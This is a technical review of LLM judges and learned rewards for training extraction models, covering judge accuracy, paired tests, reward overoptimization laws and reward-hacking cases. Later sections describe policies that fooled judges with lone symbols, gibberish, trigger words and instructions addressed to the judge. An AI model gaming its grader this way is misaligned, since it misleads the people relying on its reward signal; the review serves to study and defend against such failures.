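Most tests of judges on extraction check whether the judge can recognise a correct value, which it must do before it can grade how serious an error is. In *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction*, Laskar, Jahan and colleagues (2025) gave eight small or inexpensive models a biomedical text, the gold relations and another model's extraction. Each judge had to count the extracted relations and how many of them were correct. Seven of the eight agreed with human annotators less than half the time on all three datasets, and the best, GPT-4o-mini, stayed below 60%.

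This measure is strict because a judge has to get both counts exactly right, so one mistake in twenty relations scores the same as twenty mistakes. Much of the difficulty also came from the extractions being free text. When the researchers had GPT-4-Turbo produce extractions as both free text and JSON, every judge did better on the JSON. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy.

| Relations between | Free text | JSON |
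|---|---|---|
| chemicals and diseases | 43.2% | 67.2% |
| pairs of drugs | 47.1% | 53.9% |
| drugs and their targets | 66.4% | 72.4% |

Training on 500 human-checked examples about chemicals and diseases also helped, raising the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 from 61.8% to 75.8% on drugs and targets, above all the untrained judges. Records that follow a schema already have the helpful format, so a judge of loan records would start from the higher set of scores. Laskar and colleagues did not ask any judge how much an error mattered.

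Two other studies looked at individual fields. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) compared a judge with a person on 521 fields of bibliographic records and found 80.4% agreement, with a kappa of 0.67. Excluding publication type and digital identifier raised kappa to 0.84. On publication type, the judge was stricter than the person, who had followed a guideline that counts related types as partial matches. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), a model reviewed and corrected another model's extraction. This raised the share of values matching the ground truth from 73.3% to 80.5%, so checking a proposed value seems to be easier than finding it.

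A check can also fail badly when the wrong value appears elsewhere in the document. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) planted errors in a table of facts extracted from published studies and had a language model review it. The model noticed one of ten wrong publication dates. It approved all 40 cells whose contents had been swapped with another column or row, and gave page numbers as support. Newer models would probably do better, but a swap is a realistic error in a contract, where the borrower's and the guarantor's names both appear on the page.

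### Specialised judges and general models

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that researchers who study evaluation metrics and those who study reward models are solving the same problem but rarely read each other's work. Citations between the two fields make up less than 10% of the total. He tested metrics and reward models on each other's tasks.

The first experiment used difficult pairs of translations from a benchmark for reward models, where the task is to pick the translation that people rated higher. No one had tried a translation metric on this benchmark before. CometKiwi, a three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters, picked correctly for 86% of the English-to-Chinese pairs and 68% of the English-to-German pairs. GPT-4o, which is far larger, scored 80% and 61%. For translations into English, however, GPT-4o led by 12 percentage points on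 the German pairs and 18 on the Chinese pairs.

The second experiment tested how well models could judge whether the claims in a summary came from the original article. A model trained on human answers had a correlation of 0.59 with new human answers. Prompted judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached at most 0.50. Those two models agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, while the human annotators agreed on only 73%. The general models apparently interpreted the question similarly to each other but differently from the annotators. Gehrmann notes that the trained model may have done better partly because it learned quirks in the human labels.

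Both results support training a judge on labels for the exact question it will answer. This fits COMET-MQM's poor performance after training on general severity grades. A lender's own severity labels could give a small judge an advantage over a general model, but only on the uses those labels cover.

### Tests with one-word changes

Research on general reward models has produced harder tests of small differences between answers. For *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o wrote correct answers and versions with subtle errors, which people then checked. In one example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics, illustrates superposition, and a wrong one says "entanglement" instead. A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave a longer wrong answer 4.66.

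An accuracy score counts the first comparison as correct, because 4.48 is higher than 4.47. But if these three answers formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be −0.65 for the correct one, −0.76 for the one-word error and +1.41 for the longer wrong answer, so training would discourage the only correct answer. Tests of a judge should therefore report the size of the score gap as well as its direction, and compare that size with the gaps that length or formatting can cause.

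In 2024, the reward model with the best overall result on RM-Bench was right only 46.6% of the time when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. The best model in the later *Skywork-Reward-V2*, with 8 billion parameters, scored 93.5% on those comparisons and 96.0% overall. On a newer benchmark, RewardBench 2, it scored 87.9% on factual errors but 67.8% on whether an answer follows precise instructions. The lower score is a concern for extraction, since a schema is a set of precise instructions.

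*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction between serious and harmless differences explicit. Its judge was trained to list the differences between two answers, label each as material or immaterial, turn the material ones into criteria, and then choose the better answer. The judge earned a reward in training only if it picked the right answer, and a larger one if its reasons also matched a verified list. It scored 76.1% on RM-Bench. Chen and colleagues describe this as better than all open reward models, but their comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, which scores far higher on that benchmark.

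The approach is still attractive for extraction because a person can check the list of differences. But RightDiff defines a material difference as one that affects facts, reasoning or an explicit requirement. By that definition, a missing initial is always material, even in a payment reminder. A lender would have to replace this general definition with a separate one for each use.

### What an average hides

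Average accuracy can rank judges in the wrong order because severe errors are rare. Suppose we compare two judges on a test where a severe error determines which output is better in 2% of the pairs.

| | Severe pairs (2%) | Other pairs (98%) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 50% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Judge Y | 100% | 98% | 98.0% |

Judge X does no better than chance on severe errors, but this lowers its average score by only one percentage point, and it still ranks above judge Y. A developer who chose by the average would therefore pick the judge that cannot recognise severe errors. On a test of 1,000 pairs, the two judges' results on severe errors differ by only ten pairs.

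Besides reporting accuracy on severe errors separately, the test needs to include harmless differences that look just as large. Otherwise, a judge could score 100% on the severe errors by calling every difference severe, and as a reward it would act much like exact match.

### A paired test

A paired test makes two altered copies of a correct record. One has a harmful edit, and the other has a harmless edit of the same size in the same field. These pairs come from an invented loan record.

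| Correct value | Harmful edit | Harmless edit | Size of each edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 25,000 | 250000 | one character deleted |
| 3 March 2030 | 8 March 2030 | 3 march 2030 | one character replaced |
| not secured | now secured | Not secured | one character replaced |
| John P. Smith | John P. Smit | John P Smith | one character deleted |

Edit distance gives both edits in each row the same score, so a judge must use something else to separate them. A judge passes a pair if it grades the harmful edit as severe and the harmless one as not severe. A judge that ignores the content and calls each edit severe with probability $q$ passes with probability $q(1 - q)$, which is at most 25% and falls to zero if it calls every edit severe or none.

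Several recent tests use parts of this design. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) uses a fixed rule to make the smallest edit that turns a correct answer into a wrong one, such as changing "ascending" to "descending" in a database query. For comparison, it also adds a harmless comment to the same answers. The learned reward scored the correct version highest in 91.5% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the domain. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) pairs an edit that widens or narrows a scientific claim with one that changes only the wording, keeps the length nearly constant, and uses a separate model to verify both edits. The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) checks that a judge reverses its verdict when the meaning changes and keeps it when only the layout or phrasing changes.

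The most informative example comes from *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026), which used 48 internet standards that later standards had replaced. For each one, it included a wrong answer that cited the old standard after its replacement, and a correct answer that was identical except for an earlier date. Another correct answer cited an old standard that a newer one had amended but not replaced. A judge got credit for catching an error only if it gave the right reason. In a pilot, an open model with 32 billion parameters objected to almost every old citation whatever the date, so its catch rate alone would have been misleadingly high.

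The same idea can test whether a judge of extractions takes the record's use into account. The developer keeps the same error, "John Smith" where the document has "John P. Smith", and changes only the described use of the record, from registering the lender's claim to sending payment reminders. The error's grade should fall from "significant" to "none". A judge that gives the same grade both times has learned a general rule about initials. No similarity score could pass this test, because it compares only the text, which is identical in both cases.

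Shah and colleagues also found that extra information can make a judge worse. They gave the judges a list of replaced standards with half of the entries removed. The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each judge caught.

| Judge | With the two documents only | With the incomplete list as well |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
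| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges mostly relied on the list, even though they were also given the evidence. Warning them that the list was incomplete helped the first three catch most of the errors it had caused them to miss, but also brought back false alarms. In extraction, a gold answer that contains a drafting model's mistake could also cause a judge to miss errors, so some of the pairs should include a deliberately wrong gold answer.

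Constructed edits may also be too easy to detect. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared factual errors that a model was told to make with errors that models made unprompted, and the unprompted ones were hardest for reward models to detect. A developer should therefore use the policy's own mistakes as the harmful edits wherever possible, and construct only their harmless partners. If the judge gets 300 independent pairs right without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, but only for errors like those in the pairs.

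## How far a learned reward can be optimised before quality falls

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set does not show how long a policy can safely train against it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how far a policy can move from its starting point before true quality starts to fall. The experiments used general instructions rather than documents, so the method and the shape of the curves are more useful for extraction than the exact numbers.

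### A large model in place of human raters

Tracking true quality through many training runs would have taken an enormous number of human labels. Gao and colleagues instead let a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, define true quality. The experiment had four steps:

1. A GPT-3 policy, already tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scored both answers, and the one with the higher score counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of them for testing.
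3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these comparisons. They served as the proxies.
4. The researchers optimised the policy against one proxy at a time and used the gold model only to measure the result.

They optimised the policy by either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It generates n answers from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

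One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer a 12-million-parameter proxy picked as the number of samples grew.

| Samples | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

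The proxy chose the right answer from ten samples but a wrong one from a hundred. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so it is only a stand-in for human judgement. Results for single prompts are erratic like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

### Two curves and their peaks

The curves use the distance $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With $R$ as the gain in gold score, Gao and colleagues found

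$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constant $a$ describes how quickly quality rises at first, and $b$ how strongly the proxy's flaws reduce it later. Both depend on the optimisation method and the proxy. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to 1,000 samples and then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

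Quality peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at

$$d = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

and the whole gain is gone at $d = a/b$, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, so the peak is at

$$\log d = \frac{a}{b} - 1, \qquad R = b\,d$$

and the gain is gone at $\log d = a/b$, about 7.4 times the peak's divergence.

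For best-of-n sampling, the number of samples $n$ determines the KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - (n-1)/n$. The table uses illustrative constants, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$.

| Samples | KL divergence | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 (the peak) | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 0 |

Eight samples give more than two-thirds of the possible gain, and going far past the peak lowers quality only slightly. Best-of-n is fairly safe with these constants, because 200 billion samples is far more than anyone would draw. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives the divergence formula as an upper bound, and the true divergence may be much lower in extraction because many samples of a short record are identical. If the policy produces the same record every time, best-of-n has no effect.

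Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, and without a penalty its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The divergence at which quality peaks is also very sensitive to $b$. With $a = 1$, it is 20 when $b = 0.4$ but 7.4 when $b = 0.5$. A developer would have to know both constants precisely to calculate the stopping point in advance.

Reinforcement learning also needs much more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe divergence value found with best-of-n does not indicate a safe value for GRPO. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of divergence, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

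Theory and later experiments support the general pattern of quality rising and then falling. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as the number of samples grows. It may rise and then fall, but it can also fall from the start. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Models trained with loose limits on divergence often performed best after a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but so did a simple quadratic in $d$, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

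### What moves the peak

In the reinforcement-learning runs, $a$ hardly changed as the proxy grew, while $b$ fell steadily. A larger judge therefore gives about the same early improvement but allows training to continue for longer before quality falls.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that this benefit continues when the judge is larger than the policy. Their policies wrote stories, and their judges were language models that chose the better of two stories. A 32-billion-parameter model served as the gold judge. Replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the Elo score of a 4-billion-parameter policy from 1467 to 1630. Elo scores summarise wins in pairwise comparisons.

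The same experiments suggest that accuracy on a fixed test is a poor basis for choosing a judge. Judges trained to reason before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on such a test than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched set-ups, the policies trained with the reasoning judges peaked at lower quality. One reasoning judge also produced a better policy when its accuracy was 79.2% than in a later version with 82.3%.

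This doesn't establish that reasoning harms a judge. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, and the gold judge also answered without reasoning, so it may have favoured judges that did the same. When Raychev and colleagues had another large model compare the resulting stories, it preferred the ones from immediate-answer training in only 42 of 80 cases. In one set-up, 94% of the stories from the best point in training had the same opening line, an obvious flaw that the gold judge missed.

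In the 2022 study, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Their loss after 2,000 comparisons was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered it only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Because severe errors are rare, a judge trained on several thousand comparisons could learn a lot about extraction in general but very little about which errors are severe.

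The evidence on how policy size affects over-optimisation is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. Rafailov and colleagues found that their smallest models over-optimised most, but in their methods the policy is also the reward model, so a smaller policy is also a weaker judge. In the story experiments, larger policies peaked earlier when trained with a reasoning judge, at about step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and about step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter one. A developer who upgrades the policy may therefore need a new stopping point.

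In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. Its effect on true quality was similar to stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on their settings. A strong penalty can also stop a policy well before its quality peaks. When Raychev and colleagues varied their penalty's strength fiftyfold, the weakest setting gave the highest peak rating, 1122 compared with 357 for the strongest.

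### How the budget grows with the number of labels

The 2022 paper showed that more data helps but found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, each possible response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a prompt makes a share $p$ of all responses relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

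$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof combines two limits. A policy that stays within a divergence of $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even with a perfect judge. And $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so the data cannot help a policy find a good response outside that set. Aouad and colleagues construct a case that comes within a constant factor of the bound.

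The divergence budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Collecting ten times as many comparisons adds only about 2.3 to the budget, because $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. If $\sigma = 1$ and $p = 0.01$, an increase from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the limit on the gain from 3.26 to 3.90, or about 20%. A smaller budget misses some of the possible improvement, while a larger one risks over-optimisation.

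To test this, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found its best result with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 99.0% for plain $\log M$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. The slow growth is therefore well supported, but the square root is less certain. The experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy, so the formula still needs to be tested in full reinforcement learning.

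Aouad and colleagues also addressed a weakness of the earlier study, whose gold model always labelled the answer it scored higher as better, so the labels had no noise. Severity labels are much noisier, since even experts grade some errors differently. The trend remained when they added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. But this noise was random and mostly affected pairs of nearly equal quality. If annotators regularly overlook missing initials, their labels are wrong in the same direction each time, and more such labels will not correct the judge.

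Extraction may need less divergence from the starting policy than open-ended writing does. If the starting policy writes a perfect record for a document 20% of the time, a policy that always writes one needs a divergence of only $\log(1/0.2)$, about 1.6. For a schema of 369 fields, each right 99% of the time independently, the minimum is about 3.7. Real training will use more than this because it also changes things that don't affect correctness, such as the wording of a description. But a divergence of 20 on short records would suggest that the policy is learning a lot besides accuracy.

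Collecting fresh labels on the policy's new outputs and retraining the judge can also allow more optimisation before quality falls. If the constants stay the same across rounds, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts that covering a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, rather than one, adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final quality. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation decreased with each round, but the improvement levelled off after about three.

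### Random noise alone does not make quality fall

The hump needs an explanation, because ordinary noise in a judge's scores would not produce one. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Selecting records with high scores then partly selects for lucky noise, an effect known as regressional Goodhart. The expected true quality at a score of $s$ is

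$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of true quality, the fraction is 0.8, so a record that scores 2 points above average is about 1.6 points better than average. The judge's scores overstate every improvement by the same proportion, but a higher score still means a better record on average, however far the policy is optimised.

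Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the later fall to outputs unlike those in the judge's training data. For instance, a judge trained on data where longer answers were better might keep rewarding length when it no longer helps.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a judge makes very large errors often enough, a policy can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward without improving true quality, while hardly diverging from its starting point. The policy does this by very occasionally producing an output that the judge overrates enormously. A KL penalty cannot prevent this, because the average divergence stays tiny.

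The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested don't seem to have this problem. One model's scores for 16,000 generated texts were roughly normal, and a search for overrated texts found only very improbable ones. Using the best of them 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. A judge with a fixed range, such as grades from 0 to 1, rules out infinite rewards. But the part of the theory in which true quality keeps rising assumes that the judge's errors are independent of true quality, and Kwa and colleagues expect that this is often false.

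### The factor J

For a judge that only accepts or rejects, two error rates describe random mistakes. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong values it accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right values it rejects. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine them into

$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

$J$ is the difference between the average reward of a right value and that of a wrong one. In GRPO, the expected difference between their advantages is $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes right values more likely when $J$ is positive, favours neither when $J$ is zero, and makes wrong values more likely when $J$ is negative.

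Suppose a judge accepts 5% of wrong values and rejects 10% of right ones, so $J = 0.85$. These rates are averages over all fields, and the judge may do much worse on lost initials. The table shows the result for different acceptance rates if half the samples in a large group have the initial and half don't.

| Wrong values accepted | Right values rejected | J | Advantage of right over wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
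| 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.85 | 1.70 |
| 60% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 10% | −0.05 | −0.19 |

A judge that accepts 60% of values with lost initials still teaches the policy to keep initials, but the signal is only about a third as strong as a perfect judge's. If the judge accepts 95% of them, training teaches the policy to drop initials. The overall false-positive rate, like average accuracy, can hide this. If lost initials make up 2% of all wrong values, a judge could accept 95% of them and 3.2% of the other wrong values and still have an overall false-positive rate of 5%. A developer therefore needs to measure $J$ separately for each kind of severe error.

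Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs while randomly changing the rewards. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
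| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed at $J = 0$, as predicted. In theory, random noise with a positive $J$ only slows learning and doesn't change the final result. The runs are consistent with this but were too short to confirm it. With a KL penalty, the theory predicts that some errors remain permanently, because the penalty eventually balances the reward.

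With $J$ held at 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The formula explains why, but the reason may not carry over to extraction. When the model solves a problem only 12.8% of the time, $J/\sigma$ is 1.56 with false negatives alone and 0.68 with false positives alone, because accepting so many wrong programs makes the rewards more variable. When the model gets a field right 90% of the time, the order reverses, and $J/\sigma$ is 0.68 with false negatives alone and 1.76 with false positives alone. On easy fields, a judge that randomly rejects good values could therefore slow training more than one that randomly accepts bad ones.

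### Errors that a policy can learn to use

All of this assumes that the judge's mistakes are random among right values and among wrong values. Most judges also make systematic errors, which depend on a feature of the output, such as a format or a phrase. The policy can learn to produce that feature, which changes the judge's error rates during training.

Suppose a judge overlooks a missing initial only when the name is in capital letters, and 60% of the names in the test set are in capitals. The test then gives a false-positive rate of 60%, and $J$ is 0.30 as before. But a policy that sometimes drops initials will receive a higher average reward when it writes "JOHN SMITH" than when it writes "John Smith". As it learns to use capitals, the false-positive rate rises towards 100% and $J$ falls towards −0.10.

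In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added deliberate faults to a program that checked answers to sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They also had a perfect checker, so they could track true accuracy throughout training.

| Fault in the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| randomly changes some verdicts | slower learning, similar final accuracy |
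| rejects right answers in a common format | slower learning until the model changes format |
| accepts answers close to the right one | accuracy stops improving too early |
| accepts any output containing "Certainly" | accuracy stops improving too early |
| accepts any output containing "python" | accuracy falls to almost zero |

The near-miss fault is the closest to extraction, where a wrong digit or a missing initial gives a value that looks almost right. With this fault, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every sample then earned the same reward, which left GRPO without a learning signal. The model's answers were approximately right, and the reward did not favour exact ones.

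Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses their checker accepted, so that it accepted only those that were too high or only those that were too low. Training went worse. The checker made fewer errors at the start, but they all pushed the model in one direction. A judge of loan records that accepted repayment dates later than the correct one, but not earlier, could similarly teach a policy to write dates that are too late.

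"Certainly" and "python" led to different outcomes because of the behaviour that accompanied each word. Models that learned to write "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, whereas models that learned to write "python" produced code with an invented result. Egashira and colleagues measured how a feature relates to quality by averaging the true advantage of the outputs that contain it. Common features led to collapse when this average was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare features with a negative average usually disappeared before the model could exploit them. A developer can calculate how common a feature is and its average true advantage from labelled samples of the starting policy, but has to suspect the feature first.

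Some systematic false positives do not get worse with training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tasks whose weak unit tests accepted some wrong programs. $J$ was still positive, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow during training. However, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a small set of tasks, even though the overall results looked harmless.

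*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors and concludes that how often an error occurs matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger it. It also reports that a judge's error rates depend on which model it is judging. In one of the studies, a judge working without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. If it rejected 10% of right answers in both cases, its $J$ would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. That study involved no reinforcement learning, but $J$ could fall in a similar way as a policy improves in training, and measuring $J$ on the starting policy would not reveal the drop.

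## What happened when learned judges were used as training rewards

The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers can check a policy's answers without relying on the judge that trained it. The judge's task also resembles checking an extracted field, because it receives a question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing.

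### Rescuing right answers in mathematics

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, first examined the faults of rule-based rewards. They collected 8,000 model answers to questions from four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o label each answer right or wrong. On a sample of 1,000 answers, agreement between GPT-4o's labels and human labels had a kappa of 0.93.

Three common rule-based checkers were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but they rejected many right answers. The simplest checker, which mostly compares text, accepted 86% of a strong model's right answers on average, and the other two accepted about 92% and 93%. One typical mistake was to reject 45° where the reference had π/4. The checkers also rejected more right answers from stronger models, which could solve harder questions with more complicated answers. On a dataset of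 general science questions, the best checker accepted only 58% of right answers.

Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid. Rules check every answer first, and an answer that passes is final. A judge then examines only the rejected answers and can overturn the rejection. If the rules accept a share $r$ of the right answers, and the judge accepts a share $m$ of the right answers that the rules missed, the hybrid accepts

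$$r + (1 - r)\,m$$

On the DeepScaleR dataset, one of the better checkers had an $r$ of 0.935, and an untuned judge with 1.5 billion parameters had an $m$ of 0.50. The formula gives 0.968, the same value the researchers measured. But the judge also rechecks wrong answers that the checker rejected, and it accepts some of them, so the share of accepted answers that were right fell from 99.5% to 98.6%.

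In extraction, the first check could be exact match. No record could then score higher than the gold answer, which a judge alone does not guarantee, although a wrong value that the judge accepted could tie with it. The first check has to be strict because a hybrid can only add acceptances, so it cannot correct a similarity score that has already given "John Smith" 0.96.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, with GRPO and different rewards. The first two columns are averages over six mathematics tests, and the last is the score on a graduate-level science test. Huang and colleagues did not run the untuned judge on the last two datasets.

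| Reward | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Hybrid with untuned judge | 57.3 | | |
| Hybrid with general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Hybrid with the team's own tuned judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The untuned judge improved the average by 2.3 points over rules alone and increased training time by about a quarter. General-verifier, a judge that other researchers had trained to check answers, also beat the rules on every dataset. The largest gain was on science questions, where the rules had rejected the largest number of correct answers.

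The team's own tuned judge did much worse. Huang and colleagues had trained it from the untuned judge on about 20,000 examples that agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts. The table gives only the best checkpoint of each run, so it doesn't show how badly this one ended on DeepScaleR. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o also graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions. After about 450 training steps, the judge's reward suddenly rose while GPT-4o's grades fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with a long run of meaningless text, and the judge accepted both. The reward and GPT-4o's grades also diverged on the other two datasets.

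The tuned judge had been more accurate on the static test. Among answers that the rules had rejected, tuning raised the share of right ones that the judge recognised from 49% to 62%, averaged over the four mathematics datasets. Tuning also appears to have raised $J$, the difference between a judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. If about 7% of the rejected DeepScaleR answers were right, as the results of a random guesser suggest, $J$ was roughly 0.48 for the untuned judge and 0.56 for the tuned one. The tuned judge should therefore have provided the better training reward, and it did until the policy began producing answers of a kind that was absent from the test.

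### Which judges were easy to fool

Huang and colleagues then attacked the judges directly by pairing each of 471 questions with 13 kinds of worthless answer. The table shows how often four of these kinds succeeded.

| Judge | Claim to be correct | Lone symbol | Gibberish | Instructions to the judge | Hacked in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned judge | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.8% | 5.3% | no |
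| The team's tuned judge | 35.0% | 29.5% | 10.6% | 16.1% | yes |
| General-verifier | 22.1% | 5.9% | 18.1% | 3.6% | no |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% | no |

The untuned judge accepted almost a quarter of the lone symbols, but the policy never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the flaw. A training run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that the same judge would resist hacking by a stronger policy or in a longer run.

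The most robust judge, xVerify, is discriminative, meaning it gives its verdict directly. The other three are generative and write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. A misleading phrase in the answer can steer written reasoning, which a discriminative judge doesn't produce. Training on verdicts alone may also teach a judge to ignore features of style unrelated to correctness. Size doesn't explain the difference, because a 0.5-billion-parameter version of xVerify accepted at most 0.4% of these answers. The judges also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing out reasoning.

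xVerify also held up in training. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks throughout the run. The policy reached 21.7% on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 20.4% for the hybrid with the untuned judge and 15.3% for rules alone.

Using a larger general model as the judge is another option, but some large models still accept bad answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted at most 0.4% of the lone symbols, while a version of the same size specialised in mathematics accepted 18.9%.

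An extraction schema blocks some of these tricks before a judge is involved. A program can reject a brace in a date field or a paragraph of gibberish in a number field. Free-text fields, such as the purpose of a loan, lack this protection, and they are also where a developer most needs a judge.

### The same hotel review for every sentence

An earlier case from translation shows how completely a policy can abandon its task. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained small translation models to maximise one quality metric at a time. Their method, minimum risk training, lowers the expected loss

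$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x, y)} \sum_{\hat{y}} P(\hat{y} \mid x; \theta)\, \Delta(\hat{y}, y)$$

where $x$ is the source sentence, $y$ the reference translation, $\hat{y}$ a candidate translation and $\theta$ the model's weights. The loss $\Delta$ is larger for candidates that the metric scores lower. As in GRPO, training moves probability towards the candidates with better scores, here among 12 for each sentence.

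The table shows the results for English to German. Each row is a separate training run, and the numbers are percentage changes measured when the metric used in training peaked. A fall of more than 100% means that a positive score became negative.

| Metric used in training | Change in that metric | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | −3.0% | |
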